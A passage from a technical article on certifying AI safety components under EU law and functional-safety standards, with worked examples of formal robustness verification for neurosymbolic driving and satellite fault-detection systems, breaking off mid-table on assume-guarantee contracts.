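| a district heating supply | directly, through the AI Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| a pressure vessel that needs third-party assessment | directly, through the Act's list of product laws (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
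| a machine that needs third-party assessment | through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation (Annex I, Section B) | by 2 August 2028 |

The last row is new because the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's duties on accuracy, robustness, oversight, data, records, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, a system that meets the standards written for the AI Act will count as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements.

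The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The plant monitor clearly qualifies. The learned controller is harder to place, because it varies the pump's speed to save electricity, but a bad command could overheat the reactor. A manufacturer might argue that a reliable fallback removes the danger and so takes the controller out of the category, but the text does not settle whether it does.

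A larger uncertainty is whether compulsory third-party assessment applies to networks that stop learning before they leave the factory. According to a summary by the European Parliament, it applies to safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The plant monitor uses machine learning, but its parameters stay fixed in service. Cristal Standards (2025), a company blog, says most deployed models are fixed in this way and interprets the phrase as referring to a system's capability more than to when it learns. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If both are required, a fixed network may fall outside the category.

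Neither source has legal authority. The answer affects whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, because a safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a machine with a fixed network might therefore avoid both the third-party assessment and the high-risk requirements.

The law also treats the symbolic and learned parts of a neurosymbolic system differently. Data quality requirements cover training data if a system was trained, but only test data if it consists entirely of rules. The Omnibus lists the technologies for which an assessment body can seek approval, with separate codes for "symbolic AI and expert systems" and machine learning but none for the combination. A company with a neurosymbolic product may therefore have to find an assessor approved for both.

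### Functional safety and IEC 61508

Engineers were certifying automatic safety equipment long before the AI Act. Their general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. It applies to safety functions, such as "stop the plant when the coolant circuit leaks", and sets limits on dangerous failures, the ones that prevent the function from acting when someone needs it. There are four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act more than once a year, as the monitor does with its two leaks, the limits are:

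| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit as an average interval |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | one in 11 years |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | one in 114 years |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | one in 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | one in 11,400 years |

The limit applies to the sensor, the software and the valve that shuts off the process combined. If the valve uses half of it, half remains for the sensor and the software.

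Figures like these come from hardware, where parts wear out and fail at random. Software fails because of design mistakes, and it fails in the same way each time the same circumstances recur. IEC 61508 calls such failures systematic and mostly deals with them by prescribing how to specify, write, review and test the software, with stricter methods at higher levels. A neural network's errors are systematic too, since a network that misses a leak will miss it again given the same readings. But the prescribed methods largely assume that a reviewer can trace each piece of a program back to a requirement, and no individual weight in a network corresponds to a requirement.

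ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that engineers know as TR 5469, provides current guidance on this gap. It covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The plant monitor is an example of the first. The electricity-saving pump controller with its conventional fallback is an example of the second, and is much easier to certify because existing standards already cover the part on which safety depends.

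TR 5469 also classifies AI technology by how well those standards can handle it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. Class II technology does not fully fit them, but engineers can identify other methods to compensate. For Class III, nobody has identified an adequate set of methods. The monitor's rule would plausibly be Class I and its network Class II at best, which gives an engineer a reason to keep them separate.

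The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers information and good practice but imposes no requirements, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a guide from the certification company Nemko Digital. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440. Its first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The British standards body, BSI, adds that the series will apply to all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning, and will consider how security threats affect safety. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, provides worked examples, and the comment period for a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

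### Why testing alone is not enough

One apparent way around the difficulty is to ignore how the network works and simply run it until its failure rate is known. Suppose the plant's owner wants to show that the monitor has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

For 95% confidence, a monitor that only just fails the requirement must have at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. With λ = 10⁻⁶,

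T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3,000,000 hours

The test takes about 342 years on one machine. A single failure during the test raises that to about 542 years, or 4.7 million hours. Testing for SIL 3 takes ten times as long as testing for SIL 2.

A fleet of a hundred identical monitors could complete the test in three and a half years. They would all have to run the same software throughout, because retraining the network would restart the count of test hours from zero. They would also have to operate across the full range of real conditions, since three million hours at half load provide very little evidence about performance at full load.

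Engineers can also shorten the test by staging leaks. With two leaks a year, a limit of one missed leak per million hours means that the monitor may miss at most about 1 leak in 228. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 684 leaks without a miss, which would take 342 years to occur naturally. A test rig could produce that many in a few months. However, the result applies to real leaks only as far as the staged ones resemble them, and engineers may not think to stage an important kind of leak.

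Developers therefore look for other kinds of evidence. A proof can cover every reading within a range at once. The system's structure can rule out some failures, as an output layer does, so nobody has to estimate how often they happen. Independent safeguards reduce how reliable the learned component has to be. If a separate pressure switch catches 99 of every 100 leaks that the monitor misses, the monitor can fail once in 10,000 hours instead of once in a million. Demonstrating that lower reliability takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or about four months on ten machines.

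The calculation assumes that the monitor and the switch miss leaks independently. The switch has to catch 99% of the leaks that the monitor misses, which may be harder than catching 99% of leaks in general. Very small leaks are difficult for both devices to detect, and if the devices share a pressure line, one blockage disables both.

### Where the requirements conflict

A readable explanation may not reflect the computation. Suppose the monitor's supplier adds a screen that explains each alarm in a sentence generated by a simpler model that imitates the network. The screen shows "leak: pressure falling", but the network responded mainly to vibration. Vibration usually accompanies a leak, but it can also come from a worn bearing. The two models agree on nearly every alarm, so nobody notices the mismatch until the bearing wears out, the plant stops, and the maintenance crew looks for a leak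 because of the message on the screen. The Machinery Regulation requires the explanation to be understandable to operators, but that clause does not explicitly require it to match what the software computed.

Passing the decision through named concepts makes part of the explanation faithful. In the original monitor, "shutdown because of a leak" accurately describes how the software reached the command. A fully faithful explanation would also have to describe the network's calculation, which no operator could use in ten seconds.

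Robustness can conflict with correct function. If the monitor keeps reporting "no leak" for every change of up to 2 °C, it cannot react to a leak whose only early sign is a 1 °C change. A larger ε looks better on a certificate but may delay the alarm.

Oversight also places demands on operators. The AI Act requires people who can notice when a system goes wrong, but if the system is a monitor that acts twice a year, they have to watch a screen on which almost nothing happens. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers must avoid monitoring work that requires lengthy concentration. Most machines must have an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't rely on the operator and the emergency stop to make up for a weak monitor.

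The regulation also requires that people be able to correct autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour at any time to keep them safe. Suppose a fleet of monitors has run for two million hours without a failure when an engineer discovers that the network confuses worn bearings with leaks. If she retrains the network, those hours no longer count as evidence for the version in service. If she instead adds a rule that checks a bearing sensor before each shutdown, the hours still count as evidence for the network, but nobody has tested whether the rule would block a shutdown during a real leak.

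## Mathematical proof of robustness for a whole neurosymbolic system

One alternative to centuries of testing is to prove that the decision stays the same for every reading within a chosen distance of a recorded one. For the plant monitor, the proof has to cover every step from the sensor readings through the network and the rule to the shutdown decision. If it covers only the network, an engineer still has to work out whether small changes in several concept probabilities at once could change the decision.

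Manginas and colleagues, whose dashcam example has the same structure as the monitor, published a method for such proofs in 2025. They discuss three earlier approaches, from 2020 to 2024, that check networks together with control logic, a formal specification or ordinary program code. All three use an exact solver, which is too slow for large networks, and none can handle rules that use probabilities. Manginas and colleagues claim that their method is the first to use relaxation on systems with such rules. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, by Yang, Zhao and colleagues, had already combined logic with robustness proofs. The paper by Manginas and colleagues won the best paper award at the field's main conference, according to *Best Paper at NeSy 2025*, a note by co-author Stevinson (2025).

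### The rules become arithmetic

In the driving example, two networks process the same dashcam image. One estimates the probability of a red light and, separately, of a car in front. The other divides its confidence between braking and accelerating. Two rules connect them:

red light ∨ car in front ⟹ brake

accelerate ⟺ ¬brake

The second rule requires the car to do exactly one of the two. The system's final output is the probability that both rules hold, and the calculation that produces it is called weighted model counting:

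WMC(φ) = Σ [ Π p(v) · Π (1 − p(v)) ]

Here φ is all the rules taken together, and p(v) is the probability that variable v is true. The sum adds up the probabilities of all combinations of truth values that satisfy φ, and it is the same sum that appears inside the training penalty described earlier.

Suppose the networks output 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. Five combinations satisfy the rules:

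| Red light | Car in front | Action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | accelerate | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.024 |
| no | no | brake | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
| yes | no | brake | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.084 |
| no | yes | brake | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224 |
| yes | yes | brake | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336 |

The total is 0.724. The table treats braking and accelerating as one two-way choice because the second network's outputs always add up to one. Software that treated them as independent variables would also multiply each braking row by 0.7 for "not accelerating" and the accelerating row by 0.3 for "not braking", giving a total of about 0.497.

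Knowledge compilation avoids writing out such a table by converting the rules once into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes. To calculate a probability, the software replaces "and" with multiplication, "or" with addition and "not x" with 1 − x.

These replacements work only if the circuit has the right form. For "red light or car in front", adding the probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 gives 1.4, which is not a probability, because the sum counts images with both a red light and a car twice. The compiler therefore rewrites the statement as "a red light, or a car and no red light". The two halves can't both be true, so their probabilities can be added: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92.

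For the driving rules, the compiled circuit comes down to

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car)

With the numbers above, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The single term "brake" covers all four braking rows of the table, because a car that brakes satisfies the rules whatever is on the road.

The circuit uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which neural networks also use. Manginas and colleagues therefore attach it to the networks' outputs and export everything as one graph in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. A verifier written for networks can then process the rules as though they were a few more layers. Circuits like this can also supply a training penalty of the kind described earlier, as AIhub's *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes.

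### Intervals from the pixels to the answer

Verification starts by replacing each pixel's value with an interval that runs from ε below it to ε above it. A technique called interval bound propagation then carries these intervals through the graph, layer by layer. Most layers in a network multiply their inputs by a table of weights W and add constants b. For such a layer, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the calculation in terms of the intervals' centres μ and half-widths r:

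new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W| r

The bars mean that the absolute value of each weight is used, since a change in an input can push the output up or down. Between these layers, networks apply simple functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If the function never decreases, the software applies it to both ends of the interval.

The intervals always contain the true range, but they are often too wide. Suppose two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.3, and ε is 0.1. Neuron A adds the pixels, so its output lies between 0.6 and 1.0. Neuron B subtracts the second pixel from the first, so its output lies between 0 and 0.4. The next layer calculates A − B, and interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.2 to 1.0. But A − B is twice the second pixel, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Because interval arithmetic treats A and B as unrelated, its range is already twice as wide as the true range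 after two layers.

This can also happen in the rules. For example, the networks' intervals might be 0.5–0.7 for a red light, 0.7–0.9 for a car, 0.6–0.8 for braking and 0.2–0.4 for accelerating.

| Step in the circuit | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − red | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 − car | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car) | 0.006 | 0.060 |
| add brake | 0.606 | 0.860 |

The lowest value combines weak braking (0.6) with weak acceleration (0.2), which can't happen because the two must add up to one. If braking is 0.6, then acceleration is 0.4 and p is at least 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612. With this constraint, the exact range is 0.612 to 0.830.

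Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if the probability that the rules hold stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to the pixels. Both lower bounds are above 0.5, so interval arithmetic and the exact calculation both certify the image. If the probability of braking were instead between 0.49 and 0.69 and that of accelerating between 0.31 and 0.51, interval arithmetic would give a lower bound of 0.499 and the exact calculation 0.505. A verifier using interval arithmetic would then return "unknown", even though the system would be robust for this image.

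In theory, the verification method would never certify an image that isn't robust. But the programs that carry out the calculations can make errors, and tools have repeatedly returned wrong results in the annual verification competition.

### Why exact bounds take too long

The circuit's result changes linearly with each probability when the others are fixed, so its lowest and highest values occur when every probability is at one end of its interval. The driving example has three free probabilities (red light, car and braking), which gives 2³ = 8 combinations of endpoints to check. A system that reads five handwritten digits passes 50 probabilities to its rules, ten for each digit. In the worst case, an exact method has to search 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 million billion.

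Without a compiled circuit, each corner also needs its own weighted model count. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) explains that weighted model counting is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions. Even approximating the count with probabilistic guarantees is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, though finding one may take exponentially long.

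To compute exact bounds, an algorithm has to search among the corners (the NP part) and do a count to check each one (the #P part). Manginas, Manginas and colleagues accordingly described the problem as NP^#P-hard in the first version of their paper, but their brief argument mostly describes a slow way of solving it, which does not rule out a fast one. In the published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), they state more precisely that a yes-or-no version of the core calculation is NP^PP-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class NP^PP and is as hard as anything in it. PP is the yes-or-no counterpart of #P and includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all combinations satisfy a formula.

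Compilation does the counting once, after the engineer writes the rules, and checking a corner then takes one quick pass through the circuit. But each new image still needs an NP-hard search among the corners, so Manginas and colleagues settle for interval bounds, which take a single pass.

The initial compilation can also require too much computation. The NeSySCALE project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the computation needed for weighted model counting as an obstacle to using such systems in practice. The project plans to replace the exact count with a search that has guaranteed limits on its error. Because approximating the count is also hard, no such method is likely to be fast for every set of rules, though it may be fast for the rules that engineers write.

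### Adding handwritten digits

Manginas and colleagues tested how much precision the intervals lose in the rules, using a task where they could enlarge the rules without changing the network. The network reads single handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and is right 98% of the time. The rules add up several digits and give a probability for each possible sum. The circuit grows quickly with the number of digits. For example, two digits can add up to 17 in two ways (8 + 9 and 9 + 8), while five digits can do so in 4,335 ways.

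One verifier used intervals throughout. The other used intervals for the network, then passed the results to an exact solver for the rules. With ε at 0.001, the results were:

| Digits | Certified, intervals throughout | Certified, exact rules | Average range for the correct sum, intervals | Average range, exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 |
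| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 |

Most of the fall from 90.60% to 76.67% can be explained by the growing number of digits that must be certified. If the verifier can certify about 95.2% of single digits, and a sum is certified only when all its digits are, the expected figures are 90.6% for two digits, 86.2% for three, 82.1% for four and 78.1% for five. The exact solver's results are very close to these figures, so loose bounds in the rules explain little of the fall. They lowered the result by a further 1.64 points with five digits, and by almost nothing with fewer.

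Ordinary mistakes also explain part of the shortfall. A network that reads each digit correctly 98% of the time gets all five right in only about 90% of cases, and Manginas and colleagues count a prediction as robust only if it is correct.

The exact solver was far slower than the interval method. At ε = 0.01 it verified no sums of five or six digits within 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 threads (parallel streams of computation) and the interval method used only one. At ε = 0.001 it finished fewer than 5% of the six-digit sums. Marabou, an exact verifier that could process only the network, took an average of 314 seconds per image. The interval method finished in all fifteen settings, but the full six-digit comparison has no robustness figures because the exact solver ran out of time.

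Both methods used intervals for the network, so "exact" applies only to the rules. The comparison therefore shows that intervals lose little in the rules of this task, but not how many more sums would be certified if the network's bounds were also exact.

### Driving images

The second experiment used the dashcam videos that Giunchiglia and colleagues had annotated with rules. Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds and kept those that fitted the driving rules: the car was either moving with no red light or stopped car ahead, or it had stopped because there was one. This left 3,143 frames, each made up of 230,400 numbers. They trained two six-layer networks, a detector and a network that chooses the action, on 80% of the frames. On the remaining 20%, the detector was right 97.2% of the time and the other network 96.3%.

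The table gives the share of test frames for which the proof succeeded. The second column compares ε with one of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image, assuming the usual pixel range of 0 to 1.

| ε | As a fraction of one grey level | Frames certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% |
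| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.00% |

Each proof took about 0.09 seconds, whatever the value of ε, which is impressive for an input of this size. At that speed, a system might check new inputs while it runs and hand over to a fallback controller whenever a proof fails. Such checks are useful because a high score on test images does not prove that the system will be robust on the next image the camera records. They look feasible for the plant monitor, which has a full second between readings.

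However, the values of ε are tiny. Brightening an image by one grey level, which nobody would notice, changes every pixel by about 0.0039. The method certified nothing at a quarter of that, or about 0.001. Any pixel that differs between two images stored in whole grey levels must differ by at least one level, although resizing an image can produce values in between.

The rules contributed very little to this result. Manginas and colleagues omit the exact solver's figures because they were nearly identical, and they attribute both the running time and the accumulated error mainly to the two networks. Proofs can therefore now include a small set of rules with almost no added running time or error, but the size and sensitivity of the networks still limit them.

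Whether rules make a system easier or harder to certify depends on the rules. In digit addition, every concept affects the result, so each extra digit adds another way for the proof to fail. In the driving example, the proof succeeds if the braking probability stays above 0.5, however much the detector's outputs change. Neither experiment compares a system with rules to the same networks without them, so they provide no evidence that adding rules improves robustness.

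### What the certificates leave open

A failed proof does not show that the system is fragile, because the bounds may be too loose to prove that a robust frame is robust. The 0% figure at ε = 0.001 therefore does not show how many frames, if any, had a harmful change within range. Searching for a harmful change would settle only the cases where the search found one.

A certificate also does not cover the changes that worry equipment operators. Fog lowers the contrast of an entire scene, and dirt on a lens can hide a traffic light. Both alter pixels by tens of grey levels or more. Raising ε enough to cover fog would not help, because the system would then have to give the same answer for every change of that size, including those that replace a red light with a green one, when its answer should change.

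Small input changes have a clearer practical meaning for a plant monitor than for a camera. If a thermometer's maker guarantees its readings to within 0.5 °C, a proof with ε set to 0.5 °C shows that this error cannot change the decision for the recorded readings, which would be useful to an engineer. The monitor's input is also far smaller. Four sensors read once a second for a minute produce 240 numbers, about a thousandth of the driving networks' input. Bounds may well stay tighter on such a system, but the experiments covered only images.

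A certified answer can also be wrong. Suppose the light is red, but the detector assigns a probability of 0.1 to a red light and 0.1 to a car, and the other network assigns 0.2 to braking. The probability that the rules hold is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.848. If this probability stays above 0.5 under small changes, the method certifies the frame, and the self-driving car drives through the red light. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only whether the two networks' outputs agree with the rules.

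Even for that property, 0.5 is a lenient threshold. An image with a lower bound of 0.51 passes, although the networks' probabilities allow up to a 49% chance that a rule is broken. Since the method calculates bounds, a manufacturer could demand 0.99 instead, but would get fewer certificates. The bounds also depend on the circuit's built-in assumption that the concepts are independent.

### Tighter bounds and training for certifiability

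Manginas and colleagues propose two remedies for the small perturbation sizes. The first is to use tighter bounds. Symbolic interval propagation, one of the methods they name, tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the two-pixel example, it would store A as "first plus second" and B as "first minus second", find that A − B is twice the second pixel, and return the true range of 0.4 to 0.8. It takes more computation and still has to approximate functions such as ReLU.

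Recent results on networks without rules suggest how much larger certified perturbations could become. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari et al., 2025) certified perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as earlier methods could, but with at least 99% confidence rather than certainty. If the driving networks benefited by the same factor, the 82.64% result would move from ε = 0.0001 to about 0.00033, still less than a tenth of a grey level. Reaching one full grey level would take a factor of 39.

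The second remedy, certified training, is probably the more promising one. Ordinary training lowers the loss for each example itself, whereas certified training calculates bounds around the example and lowers the loss for the worst case within them, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent leading methods of this kind rely on interval bound propagation. Manginas and colleagues expect such training to "substantially increase" the perturbations that they can verify. They trained their own networks in the standard way, so their results are a poor guide to what a network built for verification could achieve.

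Developers who use certified training have to balance certified robustness against ordinary accuracy, an example of the conflict between robustness and correct function described earlier. Kaulen and colleagues compare training techniques using methods that optimise several objectives at once.

The joined graph is differentiable, so an engineer could in principle train the networks on the bounds of the final answer. But a car that always brakes satisfies both driving rules with probability 1 for every possible image, so training that rewarded only a certifiable answer would push the system towards always braking. The ordinary loss on labelled frames has to counteract this, as it does for the training penalties described earlier.

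A different approach is to build networks that are easier to verify from the start. In *Logic gate neural networks are good for verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) study networks that learn an arrangement of logic gates instead of numerical weights. They express robustness as a logical formula that a standard solver can check. They aim to verify global robustness, which covers all inputs, not just those near chosen test examples. They describe the networks' performance as promising.

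These results all concern networks alone, so they make the two remedies plausible but don't show that they work on a system with probabilistic rules. In August 2026, Chiatti and colleagues still described balancing assurances and scalability as a core open challenge for neurosymbolic systems, especially in complex deployments. They added that guarantees for learned components often rely on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

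### Systems that act over time

The driving proof covers one image and one decision. That roughly suits the plant monitor, which uses a minute of readings to decide whether to stop the plant, but not the learned controller that varies the pump's speed, because each of the controller's commands affects the temperatures it receives next. A proof for the controller has to follow the loop of network, rules and plant through many steps, and the bounds on the temperature widen as it does. If each one-second step widened the range of possible temperatures by 5%, the range after a minute would be almost 19 times as wide as at the start. A proof that the reactor stays below 90 °C would probably fail long before then, even if the controller were safe.

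Manginas and colleagues discuss an earlier approach, published in 2020, that does deal with time. It verifies statements about what a group of agents can bring about over a series of steps, where each agent combines a neural network for perception with hand-written control logic. But it depends on an exact solver, and its logic can't express probabilistic reasoning.

The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites two projects from 2025. One is about verifying neuro-symbolic behaviour trees, which are branching plans that select a machine's next action. The other develops "conformal" bounds on perception errors for verifying autonomous systems. Conformal methods use errors recorded on real data to calculate a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

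Unlike a limit on pixel changes, bounds of this kind could cover fog or a dirty lens if the recorded data included them. However, they hold only with the stated probability and only while new conditions resemble the recorded ones. The probability at each step also has to be very high for the bounds to hold over many steps. If a 95% bound held independently at each second, it would have less than a 5% chance of holding for a full minute. To be 95% sure of the whole minute, an engineer would need bounds that hold with about 99.9% probability at each second, and enough recorded data to justify them.

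## Proof of individual components, and arguments from parts to the whole

Manginas and colleagues could verify the driving system from pixels to decision because the networks and the rules fitted into one graph. Much industrial software includes steps, like filtering and curve fitting, that cannot fit into such a graph. Engineers can still prove properties of the parts that a verifier can process, but they need a separate argument to extend those proofs to the whole system.

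In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with a fault detector for satellites. The team came from the aerospace company Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and the EU's ULTIMATE project funded the work. The detector looks for early signs of failure in reaction wheels, which are discs spun by electric motors. When a motor speeds up its disc, the satellite turns the other way, so it can point itself without burning fuel. Repairs in orbit are usually impossible. *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) lists three space missions, including the Kepler telescope, that lost capabilities when wheels failed.

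### From friction to a diagnosis

The detector begins with a physical model of friction in the wheel's bearings:

f = f_d · sign(ω) + f_v · ω + noise

Here f is the friction torque and ω is the spin rate. Dry friction, f_d, comes from solid surfaces in contact. Its magnitude is the same at every speed, and the sign of ω gives its direction. Viscous friction comes from the lubricant and grows with speed at a rate f_v. Suppose the torque is 6 units at 100 radians per second and 8 units at 200. The slope gives f_v = 0.02, which leaves 4 units of dry friction.

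A single fit can't cover several hours of data, because dry friction jumps suddenly even in a healthy wheel, possibly when oil collects in a pocket of the bearing. The software fits the equation in a short window that slides along the data. It marks a change point wherever the fit suddenly gets worse, then estimates dry friction separately for each interval between change points. Using a closely related version of the algorithm, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues found about 26 change points in a typical run. Accounting for these changes cut the average error beyond sensor noise from 0.13 to about 0.0025, on a scale where the lowest friction is around 1.

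The detector distinguishes four anomalies, which Thales calls A to D for confidentiality, each with three levels of urgency. Anomaly A raises the average dry friction and B the average viscous friction, while C and D change the pattern of jumps between intervals. If dry friction is 4.0, 4.5, 4.0 and 4.2 in successive intervals, the jumps are +0.5, −0.5 and +0.2. A rise followed by an equal fall is typical of C, so the software enters 0.5 in a histogram of jump sizes for C and the unpaired 0.2 in another for D.

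The diagnosis then takes four steps. Threshold rules on the two averages identify B and the most urgent level of A. One neural network classifies the first histogram as "no C", C1, C2 or C3, and a second does the same for D. More threshold rules sort the remaining cases into A1, A2 and healthy. Because most of the diagnosis relies on physics, each network needs only one hidden layer of ten neurons.

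Longuet and colleagues report that the detector caught 99.6% of anomalies and that 97.1% of its alarms were real. It was worse at classifying urgency. It labelled 14.4% of D3 cases as D2 and 19.2% of D2 cases as D3, and it classified 6.7% of A1 cases as healthy.

The share of alarms that are real would probably be much lower in orbit. The labelled data include 3,221 anomalous sequences and 2,000 healthy ones, and the detector raised an alarm on 1.9% of the healthy ones. If one sequence in a thousand were anomalous, there would be about 19 false alarms for every real one. The data for the related version came from a Thales Alenia Space simulator, so the results may also depend on how closely simulated bearings resemble real ones.

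### How Marabou finds a proof or a counterexample

Longuet and colleagues verified the two networks with Marabou, the exact verifier that took 314 seconds per image in the digit experiment. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes it as originally a new implementation of Reluplex, an older procedure. Marabou is a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints. To prove that every histogram within certain limits gets the label C1, it searches for a counterexample, a histogram within those limits that gets a different label. The property is proved if Marabou can show that none exists.

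The search relies on the fact that a ReLU neuron has only two modes: off, or passing its input through unchanged. Take a network with a single neuron:

score = 1 − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.3)

The requirement is that the score stays above 0.5 when x is between 0.2 and 0.5. Up to x = 0.3, the neuron is off and the score is 1. Above 0.3, the score is 1.6 − 2x, which falls to 0.6 at x = 0.5, so the requirement holds. If x can go up to 0.6, the requirement fails, with x = 0.6 as a counterexample because the score there is 0.4.

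Ten neurons have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of modes, and within each the network is a linear function. Marabou can therefore always settle the question for the satellite's networks.

### Sampling the step that nobody could prove

Engineers care about noise in the sensor signal, but Marabou requires limits on each bar of a histogram. Proving a property of the whole detector would mean calculating every histogram that a noisy signal could produce. Longuet and colleagues could not do this because the data processing is complex numerical Python code, they knew of no formal tool that could analyse it, and the algorithm's designers had not planned for verification.

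They sampled instead, adding noise to a recorded signal ten times, calculating a histogram each time, and taking the lowest and highest value of each bar across the ten. Marabou then checked every histogram within those limits. If none received a different label, they counted the signal as robust.

Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that the limits can be wrong in both directions. Some noisy signals may produce histograms outside the limits, so a "robust" verdict may be too optimistic. The limits may also allow impossible histograms, such as ones whose bars do not add up to 100%, so a counterexample may never occur in practice.

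Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 widened the limits by only about 2% and took nine times as much computation, so the researchers settled on ten. This suggests that ten samples capture ordinary noise fairly well, but they can easily miss rare events. If noise hides a change point in one run out of a hundred, ten runs will miss that effect about 90% of the time. The result for the whole detector is therefore a test, even though one step is a proof.

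| Disturbance | What happened to the labels |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | more stable than under the other two kinds of random noise |
| Gaussian noise | higher risk of missed anomalies |
| Poisson noise | least stable, with up to 100% at risk of missed anomalies under strong noise |
| Slow sensor drift | little change |
| Missing data, 0.1% to 50% | little change for most labels |
| Rescaling of the whole signal | urgency labels often changed above 2%, but detection was fairly stable |

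All of these checks started from signals the detector had classified correctly. With every change to the signal except rescaling and missing data, the labels never stayed stable once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 35 decibels, where noise is about 1.8% of the signal's size.

The sensitivity to rescaling could matter in practice. At a steady speed, the software calculates friction by multiplying the motor current by a constant, so a 2% error in that constant rescales the friction by 2%. The ground station would probably still receive a warning, but its urgency might be wrong.

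### Regions where the label is certain

Longuet and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't depend on sampled noise. They looked for simple conditions on a histogram that guarantee its label. One condition uses a weighted sum, the total of each bar's height times its position. A histogram with 0.6 in the first bar and 0.4 in the second has a weighted sum of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Using Marabou, they proved that the network outputs C1 whenever this sum is between 1.32 and 1.83 and each bar is below a stated limit.

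The results for C3 and "no C" are similar. The weighted-sum ranges exclude 11% of the C1 histograms, 1.3% of those for "no C" and none for C3. Longuet and colleagues found no such conditions for C2 or for any of the network's answers about D, where the detector confuses urgency levels most.

The satellite could check these conditions on each new histogram, however noisy the signal was. If they hold, the proof establishes which answer the network will give, although that answer may still be the wrong diagnosis. A few inequalities could therefore replace the network in these regions, and the network would be needed only for histograms outside them.

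### Contracts between components

Proofs about individual components combine into a proof about the whole system only if each component's assumptions hold whenever the system relies on it. Engineers record these assumptions in assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component requires of its surroundings and what it guarantees when those requirements are met.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a position sensor and a neural steering controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind's sideways push, measured in metres per time step, changes by at most 1 from one step to the next.

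| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | normal operation | each reading is within 0.25 m of the true position |
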